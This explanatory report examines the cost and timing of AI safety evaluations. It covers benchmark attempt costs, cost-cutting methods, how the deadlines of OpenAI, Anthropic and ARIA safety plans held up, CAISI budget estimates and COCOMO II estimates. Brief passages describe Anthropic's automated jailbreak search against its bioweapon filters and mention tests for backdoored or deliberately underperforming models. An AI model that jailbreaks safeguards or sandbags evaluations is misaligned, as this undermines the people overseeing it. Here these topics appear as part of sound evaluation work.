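Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Astra solved three more problems, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The cheapest successful attempts at the five solved problems cost $1,586 in total, so someone who knew only about those would estimate less than 1% of the real cost. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out the number of failed attempts and the amount of computing used. Anyone who budgets from such announcements will underestimate the cost in the same way.

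Costs also varied between successful attempts at the same problem. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the official cap would have ruled them out. With a cap, a failure shows only that the system couldn't do the task for that price on that attempt. This matters when a safety evaluation is meant to show what a well-funded attacker could do.

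### Ways to spend less

The largest savings are in tests where a model answers a fixed set of questions. Many of the questions give the same information about a model, so evaluators can drop most of them. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. Another team estimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 100 questions instead of 14,000, with an error of about 2%.

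Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to remove, and each attempt is long and unpredictable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, since these best separate good agents from bad ones. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which would cut costs by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3 if all tasks cost the same. Hugging Face reports a factor of 2 to 3.5.

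The smaller set preserved rankings well but predicted an agent's score on the full benchmark much less reliably. Rankings are enough for a leaderboard, but a developer that has promised to act when a system passes a threshold needs the score itself. The tasks that almost no earlier system could solve may be the ones that show whether a new system has passed. The method also requires results from earlier systems, which a new evaluation doesn't have.

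Removing tasks can also distort the budget. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for medium-difficulty tasks. An estimate of the full benchmark's cost based on the medium tasks alone was 20.4% too low. A practical version of the method, which also sampled some tasks at random, gave an estimate 2.7% too low. They recommend using a separate random sample to estimate cost, which in their test came within 1% on this benchmark.

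Shi and colleagues shorten the attempts instead. Their program learns from records of earlier runs to predict when an agent is almost certain to succeed or fail, then stops the run and records the predicted result. In one example, an agent fixed a fault at step 23 and spent another 22 steps testing the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the program stopped about 35% of runs early, which saved 26% of the steps, and 95% of its predictions were correct. Across three benchmarks, it saved 13% to 26% of steps with 89% to 97% accuracy. The program needed more than 21,000 past runs to learn from, so a team can't use it on a new evaluation. Stopping a run early also leaves no record of what the agent would have done next, which is a drawback if the evaluator is looking for bad behaviour as well as failure.

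If the aim is only to choose between agents, a team can save much more with successive halving, which spends a little on every candidate, drops the worse half, and repeats. Testing 34 agent set-ups on all 48 tasks in Srinivasan and Menzies' data cost $5,400. The target was to choose, in 80% of cases, an affordable set-up whose score was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable one. Successive halving could reach this target with $354, or 6.55% of the full cost. This simulation assumed that the team knew the cost of each attempt in advance. When the team didn't know, every simulated search with a budget of 10% of the full cost overspent, though only by $3.04 on average. A safety team could use the method to choose its agent software, then pay for a full run to get the score.

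An evaluation that involves training models can hardly be made cheaper, because shortening the training would change what the evaluation measures. Assessing one new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 scientific data sets, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each and costs about $2,400. One attempt at MLE-Bench's 75 competitions takes 1,800 hours of processor time, which costs about $2,700, not including the agent's tokens.

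### Running the example suite

Suppose that an AI system's attempt at one of the example suite's 8-, 16-, 40- or 80-hour tasks costs $10, $20, $50 or $100 respectively. (These and the other figures here are illustrative.) The mean is $45. A team that tests four systems in two settings, with five repeats, will make

40 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 1,600 attempts,

at a cost of $72,000. Programs do the grading. If staff read one record in ten, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, that adds $8,000 and brings the round to $80,000. Six such rounds would cost more than the $464,000 for building the tasks and baselines.

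A pilot on only the 8- and 16-hour tasks would be quick, but it would give a mean of $15 per attempt and so a forecast of $24,000 for all the attempts, instead of $72,000. Trying one task of each length would cost $180 and give a mean of $45. A real team should try several of each, because costs also vary among tasks of the same length.

One system accounts for $18,000 of the $72,000. If the cost of testing the best model rises 3- to 18-fold in a year, testing that system's successor will cost $54,000 to $324,000. Each system makes 400 attempts, so a cap of $200 per attempt would limit the cost to $80,000, but it would probably cut off some attempts at the longest tasks.

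The team could save money by making only one attempt per task, but small differences between systems would then be hard to detect. Srinivasan and Menzies show that, with one attempt per task, two systems must differ on at least six tasks, all in the same system's favour, before the usual statistical test can tell them apart. With 40 tasks, that is a gap of 15 percentage points. Repeated attempts would make each system's score more reliable, but they can't make up for having only 40 tasks, and adding more would mean paying for new tasks and baselines.

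## How have the budgets and dates of AI safety programmes held up?

The costs discussed so far are for single evaluations. Governments and AI companies also announce budgets and deadlines for whole safety programmes, and some of those deadlines have now passed. Most of the plans with deadlines come from OpenAI, Anthropic and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

A plan is late if the organisation delivers what it promised, but after the date it first announced. It is cancelled if the organisation stops the work, and redefined if the organisation changes the goal. An organisation can also meet a date by its own measure, meaning that it decides for itself whether it has kept its promise. Some plans fit more than one of these descriptions.

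| Plan | Announced | Sum and deadline | Outcome by 19 October 2026 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the control of superintelligent AI | July 2023 | 20% of computing power secured by then; July 2027 | Cancelled, May 2024 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: "automated research intern" | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met on its own measure | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due | – |
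| ARIA: Safeguarded AI programme | Early 2024 | £59m; end of 2027 | Redefined | ARIA |
| ARIA: machine-learning award within that programme | June 2025 | £18m; end of 2027 | Cancelled, November 2025 | ARIA |
| Anthropic: report on data retention | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Met, 29 March | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: start long-shot security projects | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as met, 2 April | Anthropic |
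| Anthropic: policy proposals | February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met, 8 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: study of extreme security | April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Late and partly redefined, 30 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: prototype for verifying model outputs | April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Met, 30 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: checks on Claude's constitution | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Cancelled after the deadline, partly achieved | Anthropic |
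| Anthropic: automated search for jailbreaks | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Met, 6 October 2026 | Anthropic |

Only ARIA's plans included a sum of money. A proposal for an American government body is the best source for a budget that shows how its figures were calculated.

### The price of a government testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing advanced AI, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In March 2024 the White House requested $50 million for the institute for the following financial year, according to the *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) by the Center for AI Policy, which lobbies for AI safety rules. CAISI has about $15 million for 2026. Congress granted up to $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

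The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to carry out all the tasks assigned to it in the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It sorted the tasks into four groups and estimated staff numbers by talking to people at evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at the UK AI Security Institute. For each technical post, it multiplied a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover other employment costs, giving about $350,000. It then added support staff, overhead, contracts and computing as percentages.

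The first four amounts below are IFP's own. The others apply its published percentages, with one support post for every six technical posts.

| Item | Basis | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | IFP's estimate | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | IFP's estimate | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | IFP's estimate | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | IFP's estimate | 10.2 |
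| Support staff | one-sixth of the above | 8.7 |
| Overhead | 10% of all staff costs | 6.1 |
| Contracts and grants | 10% of staff costs and overhead | 6.7 |
| Computing | 8% of staff costs and overhead | 5.3 |
| Total | | about 79 |

IFP's total is $84 million, so these percentages leave about $5 million unexplained. The gap would be about $10 million at the other end of IFP's range, with one support post for every ten technical posts. IFP also notes that using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers.

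The estimate for computing is probably the weakest, because it depends on the number of staff, not the number of models CAISI tests. If the whole $5.3 million paid for testing the newest models, and the cost of testing the best model tripled in a year (the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found), the same work would cost about $16 million the next year. IFP also assumes that finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". METR's experience suggests otherwise, since it removed or changed 40% of its tasks in one update.

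IFP calls its staffing estimates conservative for tests of hidden backdoors in AI models and of resistance to attack. Nobody yet knows how to build good tests of this kind, so CAISI could usefully employ many more people on them.

Other proposals range from $26 million to $155 million a year. IFP priced a smaller version of CAISI at $26 million a year, close to the $27 million that the White House requested for 2027. A draft House bill would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computing facilities, at $67 million to $155 million a year plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up.

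Most of that difference is in how much the centre would do. IFP's $26 million version would run basic evaluations and meet with industry twice a year, but it would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies. The centre can hardly go over budget, because Congress sets the sum in advance. If testing costs more than expected, the centre will do less of it, so judging the estimate would require comparing the tests it ran with those it had planned.

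### Cancelled plans

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. OpenAI admitted that success was not guaranteed and, in a footnote, defined success as evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. This test is stricter than those in most later plans because outsiders decide whether the team has met it.

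The team lasted about ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would merge the team into its wider research. The team's deadline of July 2027 has not yet arrived.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed people who said that OpenAI never came close to providing the promised computing power and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike supported part of the account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

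One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a team with 1% of the computing power after its first year would have been on schedule, so the promise was almost impossible to break before its final year.

ARIA cancelled part of its programme for a different reason. Safeguarded AI aims to provide mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely in critical settings such as power grids. In June 2025 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited applications for a single £18m grant to run the programme's machine-learning research from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had to write up to 50 pages and find at least £3.6m in conditional funding from elsewhere. They also had to predict how their results would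 improve over the two years, and how much of that improvement would come from general progress in AI.

Applications for the £18m closed on 1 October, but by 28 November ARIA had stopped the selection because AI had improved faster than it expected when it designed the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. He had already thought he would more likely than not reject every applicant.

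The cancellation cost ARIA little, because it had paid a handful of teams to prepare proposals but had not yet awarded the £18m. The decision relies on another forecast, that commercial models will develop those abilities by the end of 2027. If they don't, ARIA will have cancelled work that it needed.

Anthropic aimed to have more systematic checks by 1 October 2026 that its training followed its published constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of finished and abandoned safety goals, shows that it dropped this goal on 19 October. It had kept the constitution up to date and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than planned. A separate process for reviewing training data had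 found nothing that existing reviews missed, so Anthropic no longer runs it routinely.

In February, Anthropic expressed high confidence in the parts of the assessments that did not depend on interpretability, and only moderate confidence in the parts that did. The tests on misaligned models were apparently among the high-confidence parts, but Anthropic reports falling short on them.

These cancellations are weak evidence of how long the work would have taken. OpenAI closed its team after less than a quarter of the planned time, and ARIA's machine-learning project never started.

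### Late and redefined plans

Safeguarded AI has kept its stated budget and expected end date while changing what it funds. The programme's web page still gives the budget as £59m (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). In May 2026 the new programme director, Ammann, still expected the programme to finish at the end of 2027 (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). But ARIA has moved £18m, or 31% of the budget, to software tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs. It has also dropped a planned funding round for uses in physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity.

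ARIA's reasons include politics as well as the speed of AI progress. The original plan was also meant to build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a safety specification. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on such a rule has become less likely. Even a perfect forecast of the programme's costs could have missed this political change.

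Without the machine-learning team, some deadlines elsewhere in the programme can also no longer be judged met or missed as written. Under the 2025 plan, that team was to approve the requirements for the new software in May 2026 and take over the finished code in August or September 2027. Ammann now lists maintenance of the tools after the programme ends among the open questions.

Anthropic's study of extreme security is the only plan in the table that clearly ran late. It was meant to examine how the company could work under very strict protection, for example on isolated networks. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic set a deadline of 15 May for the first phase, which would include an inventory of the components it would need and a first look at costs and timelines. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September, saying it wanted to use the resources for more urgent security improvements.

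The first phase therefore took 181 days instead of 43, more than four times as long. Anthropic's archive lists it as completed on the revised date. The company says it built prototypes and the inventory and "broadly achieved the substantive components", but put other work ahead of physical security controls. That decision caused the delay, and nothing suggests that the work itself took four times the planned effort.

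Small changes in wording can also move a deadline. Anthropic promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July 2026 it changed the wording so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but deployment normally comes after training, so the public may have to wait longer.

Outsiders can see these changes only because Anthropic keeps a dated log of them. In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) also promises to try to avoid weakening goals "because we simply can't execute". Few organisations publish their old goals alongside the outcomes, and one that does will look less reliable than one that changes the goals on its website without saying so.

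### Dates that organisations met

Some of the goals that Anthropic met required very little. It finished its report on data retention three days early, but the report is internal, so outsiders cannot judge it. The company had promised to announce within six weeks of the report whether it would set a new goal, and it announced six days before that deadline that it would not. It recorded the choice of security projects as complete one day after the target date, and its policy proposals as complete one week after. The log gives only dates "by" which the work was finished, so both may have been on time.

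Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method by 1 January 2027 that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. It was only moderately confident of meeting this goal, because this was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict.

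Anthropic declared the goal complete 87 days early. The new automated system attacked the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic compared its results with the best human entries from earlier bounties, on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

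This is the best evidence in the table that a dated research goal can succeed, because Anthropic described the test in advance and then published numbers. But Anthropic ran the test and judged the result itself, and the comparison covered only biological weapons, although the original goal also mentioned chemical weapons. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account.

Outsiders have less evidence for checking OpenAI's announcement about its "automated research intern". In October 2025 the company set a target of September 2026 for the intern and March 2028 for a full AI researcher, and warned that it might fail completely. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". Fortune (2026) also reported the success as measured by the company's own metrics. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under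 human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

That definition leaves open questions such as how often the system has to succeed and how much help it may have. A system that completes one in five such tasks can do some tasks that take a few days, but few people would hire an intern with that success rate. An outside evaluator could settle this by agreeing on a set of tasks and a pass mark before the deadline.

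The March 2028 target has the same problem. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for a fully autonomous researcher, able to run independent projects. In 2026 OpenAI wrote of a researcher that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. A system could meet the second description without meeting the first. The target also overlaps with the plan that OpenAI abandoned in 2024. The Superalignment team's first big goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and OpenAI hoped at the time to solve the whole alignment problem by July 2027, eight months before it now expects to have the automated researcher.

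Even a date that an organisation meets may not have been a forecast. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and hopes that they will act as a "forcing function", pushing departments to work together. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the goals non-binding. A manager who wants to motivate staff may set a date that they have a 30% chance of meeting, while a manager who wants to look reliable may set a date with a 95% chance. An estimator who doesn't know how the date was chosen cannot treat it as a P50 or a P80.

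Some goals on Anthropic's current roadmap will be hard for outsiders to assess. One is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a policy proposal on slowing AI development or an explanation of why the company decided not to publish one, so Anthropic will miss this goal only if it publishes neither in time. Another is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic has removed sensitive details from the public version of the roadmap because they could help attackers.

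### Why there is no average overrun

Other fields have enough finished projects to calculate a typical overrun. Anthropic's goals show what happens if someone tries it here. Six of the seven in the table have a completion date. The overrun of each is

(actual duration − planned duration) ÷ planned duration,

using the dates in Anthropic's log and counting from when it set the goal.

| Goal | Planned days | Actual days | Overrun |
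|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 41 | 38 | −7% |
| Start security projects | 41 | 42 | +2% |
| Policy proposals | 132 | 139 | +5% |
| Study of extreme security | 43 | 181 | +321% |
| Prototype for verifying outputs | 181 | 181 | 0% |
| Search for jailbreaks | 316 | 229 | −28% |

The average overrun is 49%, but the five goals other than the security study finished 5% early on average. Measured against its revised deadline, the study would have no overrun. The median, about 1%, is less sensitive to that one delay, but it comes from six goals at one company within eight months, most of them much smaller than a research programme.

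The calculation also leaves out the goal that Anthropic retired, because it has no completion date. Superalignment and ARIA's machine-learning project would be left out for the same reason. An average based only on completed plans will be too optimistic if organisations tend to cancel the ones that are going badly. But ARIA cancelled its project for the opposite reason, so the size of the bias is unclear.

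Costs are worse documented than dates. OpenAI promised a share of its computing power without saying what that was worth, and Anthropic has published no budgets for its goals. ARIA has published sums, but its £59m budget is fixed, so it would not show an overrun even if the programme delivered only half of what was first planned. A useful comparison would need the original list of deliverables, the spending on each, and a record of which were delivered.

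The plans that outsiders know about are not a fair sample either. Kahn could investigate Superalignment because OpenAI had announced it and several people were willing to talk. If a company misses an internal deadline, outsiders may find no record of it. Such hidden failures could make the visible record look better than the truth, though journalists' attention to public failures could make it look worse.

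Whether the example suite is finished on time depends on what counts as finished. Suppose the team builds at a steady rate and has 30 of its 40 tasks after the planned 12 months. It could declare the 30-task version complete and report that it finished on time. If it continued until it had all 40, it would take 16 months and report a 33% overrun, despite working at the same speed and delivering more.

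The funder can prevent this by agreeing before the work starts on the number and length of the tasks, the checks each must pass, and an outside person to decide whether they have passed. The team should keep its first budget and deadline on file when it revises them, and record whether each change came from slow work, a new priority or progress in AI. If it stops early, it should report what it had spent and finished by then.

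## Can a formula fitted to past software projects estimate this work?

The budget for the example suite still has no figure for its 10,000 lines of supporting software. Engineers developed parametric estimates for this kind of work, and a formula fitted to past software projects can estimate its cost in minutes. Formulas can't yet estimate the cost of tasks, baselines or research, because there is no agreed way to measure their size and nobody has collected data on enough finished projects.

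In 1976 Robert Walquist, a manager at the aerospace company TRW, had just signed proposals for more than $50 million of software. According to *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016), he complained to his colleague Barry Boehm that nobody could explain why the cost was $50 million rather than $30 million or $100 million, except that the best available experts had agreed on it. Boehm gathered data on 63 finished projects and in 1981 published a formula, the Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO). Its successor, COCOMO II, uses more inputs.

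### How COCOMO II works

The constants below come from the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), whose authors fitted them to 161 projects. The main equation is

effort = A × size^E × effort multipliers,

with effort in person-months of 152 hours, size in thousands of lines of code, and A = 2.94. The exponent is

E = B + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors),

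with B = 0.91. If E were exactly 1, twice as much software would take twice the effort. Above 1 it takes more than twice, mainly because more people have to coordinate and more parts have to fit together. The estimator rates the project on each scale factor and looks up the value.

| Scale factor | What the estimator rates | Worst | Nominal | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedentedness | Similarity to earlier projects | 6.20 | 3.72 | 0 |
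| Development flexibility | Freedom to depart from fixed requirements | 5.07 | 3.04 | 0 |
| Risk resolution | How much of the design and risk the team settles early | 7.07 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Team cohesion | How well developers, customers and users cooperate | 5.48 | 3.29 | 0 |
| Process maturity | How well organised the development process is | 7.80 | 4.68 | 0 |
| Resulting exponent E | | 1.23 | 1.10 | 0.91 |

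The formula also has 17 effort multipliers, each equal to 1.00 when its rating is nominal. The multiplier is 0.76 for very capable programmers, for example, and 1.26 for software whose failure could kill someone.

These ratings can matter more than size. Menzies and colleagues list 17 NASA projects with all their ratings. One project of 23,000 lines took 492 person-months, while another of 173,000 lines took 329. With nominal ratings, COCOMO II would give 92 and 850 person-months. With the listed ratings, it gives about 381 and 475, mainly because the smaller project was more complex, used most of its processor and memory, and had only basic programming tools. The first estimate is 23% too low and the second 44% too high. Using the ratings makes both estimates far more accurate, but a 44% error is still too large for most budgets.

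A second equation turns effort into calendar time:

schedule in months = C × effort^F, where F = D + 0.2 × (E − B),

with C = 3.67 and D = 0.28. F is usually about a third, so a project with eight times the effort takes roughly twice as long, with about four times as many people.

### The software for the example suite

With nominal ratings throughout, the calculation for 10,000 lines is

E = 0.91 + 0.01 × 18.97 = 1.0997

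effort = 2.94 × 10^1.0997 = 37.0 person-months

schedule = 3.67 × 37.0^0.318 = 11.6 months.

This implies an average staff of about three. At 152 hours a month and $100 an hour (illustrative, like the suite's other figures), the software costs about $562,000. Adding the $464,000 for tasks and baselines brings the suite's total to about $1.03 million, more than half of it for software.

The estimate of about $562,000 may be too high. It implies fewer than two lines of code per hour of work, including design, testing, documentation and management. The 161 projects used to fit the formula came from companies, government, non-profits and the aerospace industry, and a small group writing research tools may well be quicker. An estimator can try to allow for this by rating the analysts and programmers at the 75th percentile and placing the whole team in one location. Those ratings multiply the cost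 by 0.85 × 0.88 × 0.80, or 0.60, which reduces it to about $336,000. Two estimators could easily disagree about these three judgements, which together lower the estimate by $226,000.

The 11.6-month estimate leaves out early planning and the final handover. Adding the manual's typical allowance of 12.5% for each brings the total to 14.5 months, longer than the planned 12, though the manual cautions that both phases vary a great deal. Baseliners also need working software before they can start. In COCOMO II, finishing the main development in 75% of the normal time, or 8.7 months, would multiply the effort by 1.43 and add about $242,000, while taking longer than normal would not reduce the cost.

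### How the formula treats novelty

Novelty affects the estimate mainly through a factor called precedentedness, which ranges from "thoroughly unprecedented" (6.20) to "thoroughly familiar" (0). Moving from the most familiar rating to the least raises the exponent by 0.062, which multiplies the estimate for 10,000 lines of code by 10^0.062, or 1.15. The software would cost $516,000 if the team had built many similar systems and $595,000 if nobody had built anything like it. In the 1998 edition of the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual*, the factor ran from 5 to 0 and the difference was 12%.

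The effect depends on size, because the factor is in the exponent:

| Lines of code | Extra effort for a thoroughly unprecedented project |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

Below 1,000 lines the effect reverses, so the formula estimates a 4% lower cost for a 500-line program if it is unprecedented. This happens only because the formula measures size in thousands of lines.

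The pattern makes some sense for a very large system. If hundreds of people are building something unfamiliar, they will misunderstand each other and their parts won't fit together. In a small safety evaluation, the difficulty is more likely to be that nobody knows whether the test can work. For example, no one has reliably detected whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Software to do this might need only 2,000 lines, and at that size COCOMO II would add 4% to the effort estimate for the lack of precedent.

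Even the worst rating describes fairly ordinary work, and the scale has no rating for a project that may be impossible. In the manual's more detailed table, a team with the worst rating has a general understanding of what the product is for, moderate experience with related systems, and a considerable need for new algorithms.

Other inputs partly make up for this. If the team has less than two months' experience with this kind of application (a multiplier of 1.22), the software is fairly complex (1.17), and the systems it runs on change substantially every two months (1.15), the estimate with the worst precedentedness rating rises to 64 person-months, or $977,000. But the experience multiplier depends on the team, so a team with six years' experience gets 0.81 instead of 1.22. If the other multipliers are nominal, that team's estimate for thoroughly unprecedented software is 32 person-months,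 less than the 37 for an average team on an average project.

An estimator can represent novelty better in COCOMO II by allowing for code that the team will throw away, which the formula adds to the project's size. If the team discards 2,000 lines on the way to a finished 10,000, the estimate rises by 22%, more than it would from moving the precedentedness rating from one end of its scale to the other. If the team has to write everything twice, the estimate rises to 79 person-months, or about $1.2 million. The estimator still has to predict how much code the team will discard, which is the hard part for a new kind of evaluation.

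### Finding something to count

Even with perfect multipliers, the formula needs an estimate of the software's size. COCOMO II usually excludes test software that the team doesn't deliver to the customer. An evaluation consists largely of test software, so a careless reading of this rule could put its size close to zero. But the manual allows the estimator to count such code if the team develops it as carefully as a product, with its own reviews, test plans and documentation. The example suite's 10,000 lines should qualify.

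The tasks are harder to measure than the software, because an expert may spend many hours writing a FrontierMath problem without producing any code. In the example suite, the formula covers about 5,600 hours of software work but not the other 3,200 staff hours or the 2,880 baseline hours.

Function points, the main alternative to lines of code, measure what a program does for its users by counting inputs, outputs, stored files and similar features. COCOMO II converts them to lines of code using a table that gives 53 lines per point for Java but has no entry for Python, the language of much current AI software. More seriously, function points ignore the difficulty of a task. At the manual's average weights, a scoring program that takes in one answer and returns one score gets four points for the input and five for the output. That total of nine is the same whether the answer took a skilled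 person 8 hours or 80 hours to produce.

COSMIC, an international group, maintains a widely used method of counting function points. The ISO/IEC (2011) standard for this method excludes software with complex mathematical algorithms, such as simulations and self-learning software. COSMIC has since set up an AI taskforce, which has published work on sizing the requirements of chatbots (*AI software sizing taskforce activities*). But COSMIC acknowledges on its *Industry Context* page that "a considerable amount of new highly specialized knowledge" is still necessary. A method for sizing chatbots also might not work for sizing tests of them.

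Minkiewicz suggests adding the size, quality and uniqueness of the data set to the usual inputs, along with information about model training. Counting data points alone would not be enough, because she puts the cost of labelling one by hand at anywhere from $0.02 to $15. Counting the tasks in an evaluation has the same problem, because their costs also vary, though task length accounts for some of the variation.

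It is unclear what unit a formula would use to measure alignment research. Lines of code could be used to estimate the cost of a team's experimental software, but they are a poor guide to the effort needed to reach a result, because the length of a program doesn't determine whether it tests an important idea or leads nowhere. The number of experiments would be a more natural measure, but it is hard to know in advance because researchers usually choose the next experiment after seeing the results of the last one.

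### The missing projects

The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG) is a non-profit that has collected data on finished software projects since 1997. It says in *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Projects* (2026) that it can't provide a productivity benchmark for AI projects because its questionnaire has no category for them, so it can't identify them reliably. Some probably appear under labels such as "Business Intelligence", but a sample drawn from those labels would be incomplete and biased.

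In ISBSG's existing data, projects with uncertain requirements spend a larger share of their effort on specification and design, and a smaller share on building. ISBSG reasonably expects the same of AI projects but has no labelled sample to confirm it. By AI projects, it means products that contain AI, such as recommendation systems. The shortage of data is probably worse for safety evaluations, because they are a much smaller category and developers and institutes often build them privately.

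COCOMO's data are also getting old. *Collecting Data for the New COCOMO III* (Clark, 2019) reported that a draft of the next version was ready but still had to be calibrated with real projects. In February 2024, the research centre behind the model was still presenting COCOMO III as research (Boehm CSSE, 2024).

Better tools can make constants fitted to past projects wrong. The COCOMO II manual describes a project from around 1991 in which a program automatically translated most of the old code. COCOMO's estimate was 152 person-months, but the work took 35. The manual adds a separate equation for translated code. AI coding assistants may require a similar correction.

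### Evidence in favour of the formula

Despite these problems, COCOMO II has done surprisingly well against newer methods. Menzies and colleagues compared them on four sets of projects that organisations had recorded in COCOMO's format. They hid one project at a time, trained the methods that needed training on the rest, and used each method to estimate the hidden project's effort. The scores below give the error as a percentage of the error from using another project's effort, picked at random, as the estimate. Lower is better, and 100 is no better than a random pick.

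| Projects | Number | COCOMO II | Regression tree | Most similar project | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1980 | 63 | 3 | 13 | 30 | 75 |
| NASA, to 1993 | 92 | 15 | 34 | 33 | 53 |
| Mixed, to 2005 | 93 | 13 | 14 | 22 | 94 |
| NASA, to 2010 | 17 | 34 | 46 | 49 | 90 |

The first row is not a fair test, because COCOMO II's developers used those projects to fit the model. The last row is stronger evidence, because those projects finished up to ten years after the calibration and no method beat COCOMO II with its original constants. With only 17 projects, though, its lead over the regression tree and over estimates based on the most similar project was not statistically clear. Two more recent methods did no better than COCOMO II on any of the four sets. Estimates from line counts alone had larger errors on all four, though the difference was again unclear for the newest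 projects.

Boehm co-wrote the paper, so he was testing his own model. The results apply only to projects with all the ratings recorded, and the newest projects are now 16 years old. The researchers also knew each project's final line count, which a forecaster has to guess. A follow-up by members of the same team, *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation* (2016), concludes that its results remove a major objection to using such models. On a single project, a wrong guess can still have a large effect. Early size estimates can be wrong by a factor of four, and COCOMO II gives 17 person-months if the example suite needs 5,000 lines but 79 if it needs 20,000.

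A formula also gives an answer in seconds, whereas Menzies and colleagues calculate that one elaborate exercise in expert estimation took 48 working days of the experts' time. They cite research suggesting that the best estimates combine several methods, which is easier if one of them is this quick.

Organisations can improve COCOMO II's estimates by fitting A to their own projects. The manual recommends using at least five. The estimator divides each project's actual effort by the formula's estimate, then multiplies A by the geometric mean of these ratios. Suppose the builders of the example suite have finished five software projects, which took 40%, 50%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the effort that COCOMO II predicted. The geometric mean is 0.545, so A falls from 2.94 to 1.60. The estimate for the 10,000 lines is now 20 person-months, at a cost of about $306,000, and the estimate for the whole suite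 is about $770,000.

That saving of $256,000 comes from five records that most teams could easily keep. COCOMO's forerunner at TRW, which relied partly on the company's own data, came within 30% on all but one of 20 projects and within 15% on most, though matching known results is easier than predicting new ones. Menzies and colleagues also tried fitting their models to small sets of projects and using fewer rating levels, and concluded that the method need not be expensive for a new organisation to adopt.

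### A formula for evaluations

An evaluation team could fit a similar formula to its tasks. One possible version is

staff hours = N × (a × D × L^b + c × R).

N is the number of tasks and L is their length in skilled hours. D is a multiplier for the domain, such as cybersecurity or biology. R is the number of times AI systems attempt each task, across all repeats, systems and settings. The constant a sets the basic effort of creating a task, b determines how fast that effort grows with length, and c is the average staff time for checking the record of an attempt. If tasks differ in length, the team can apply the formula to each length and add the results. Shared software and baselines need separate estimates.

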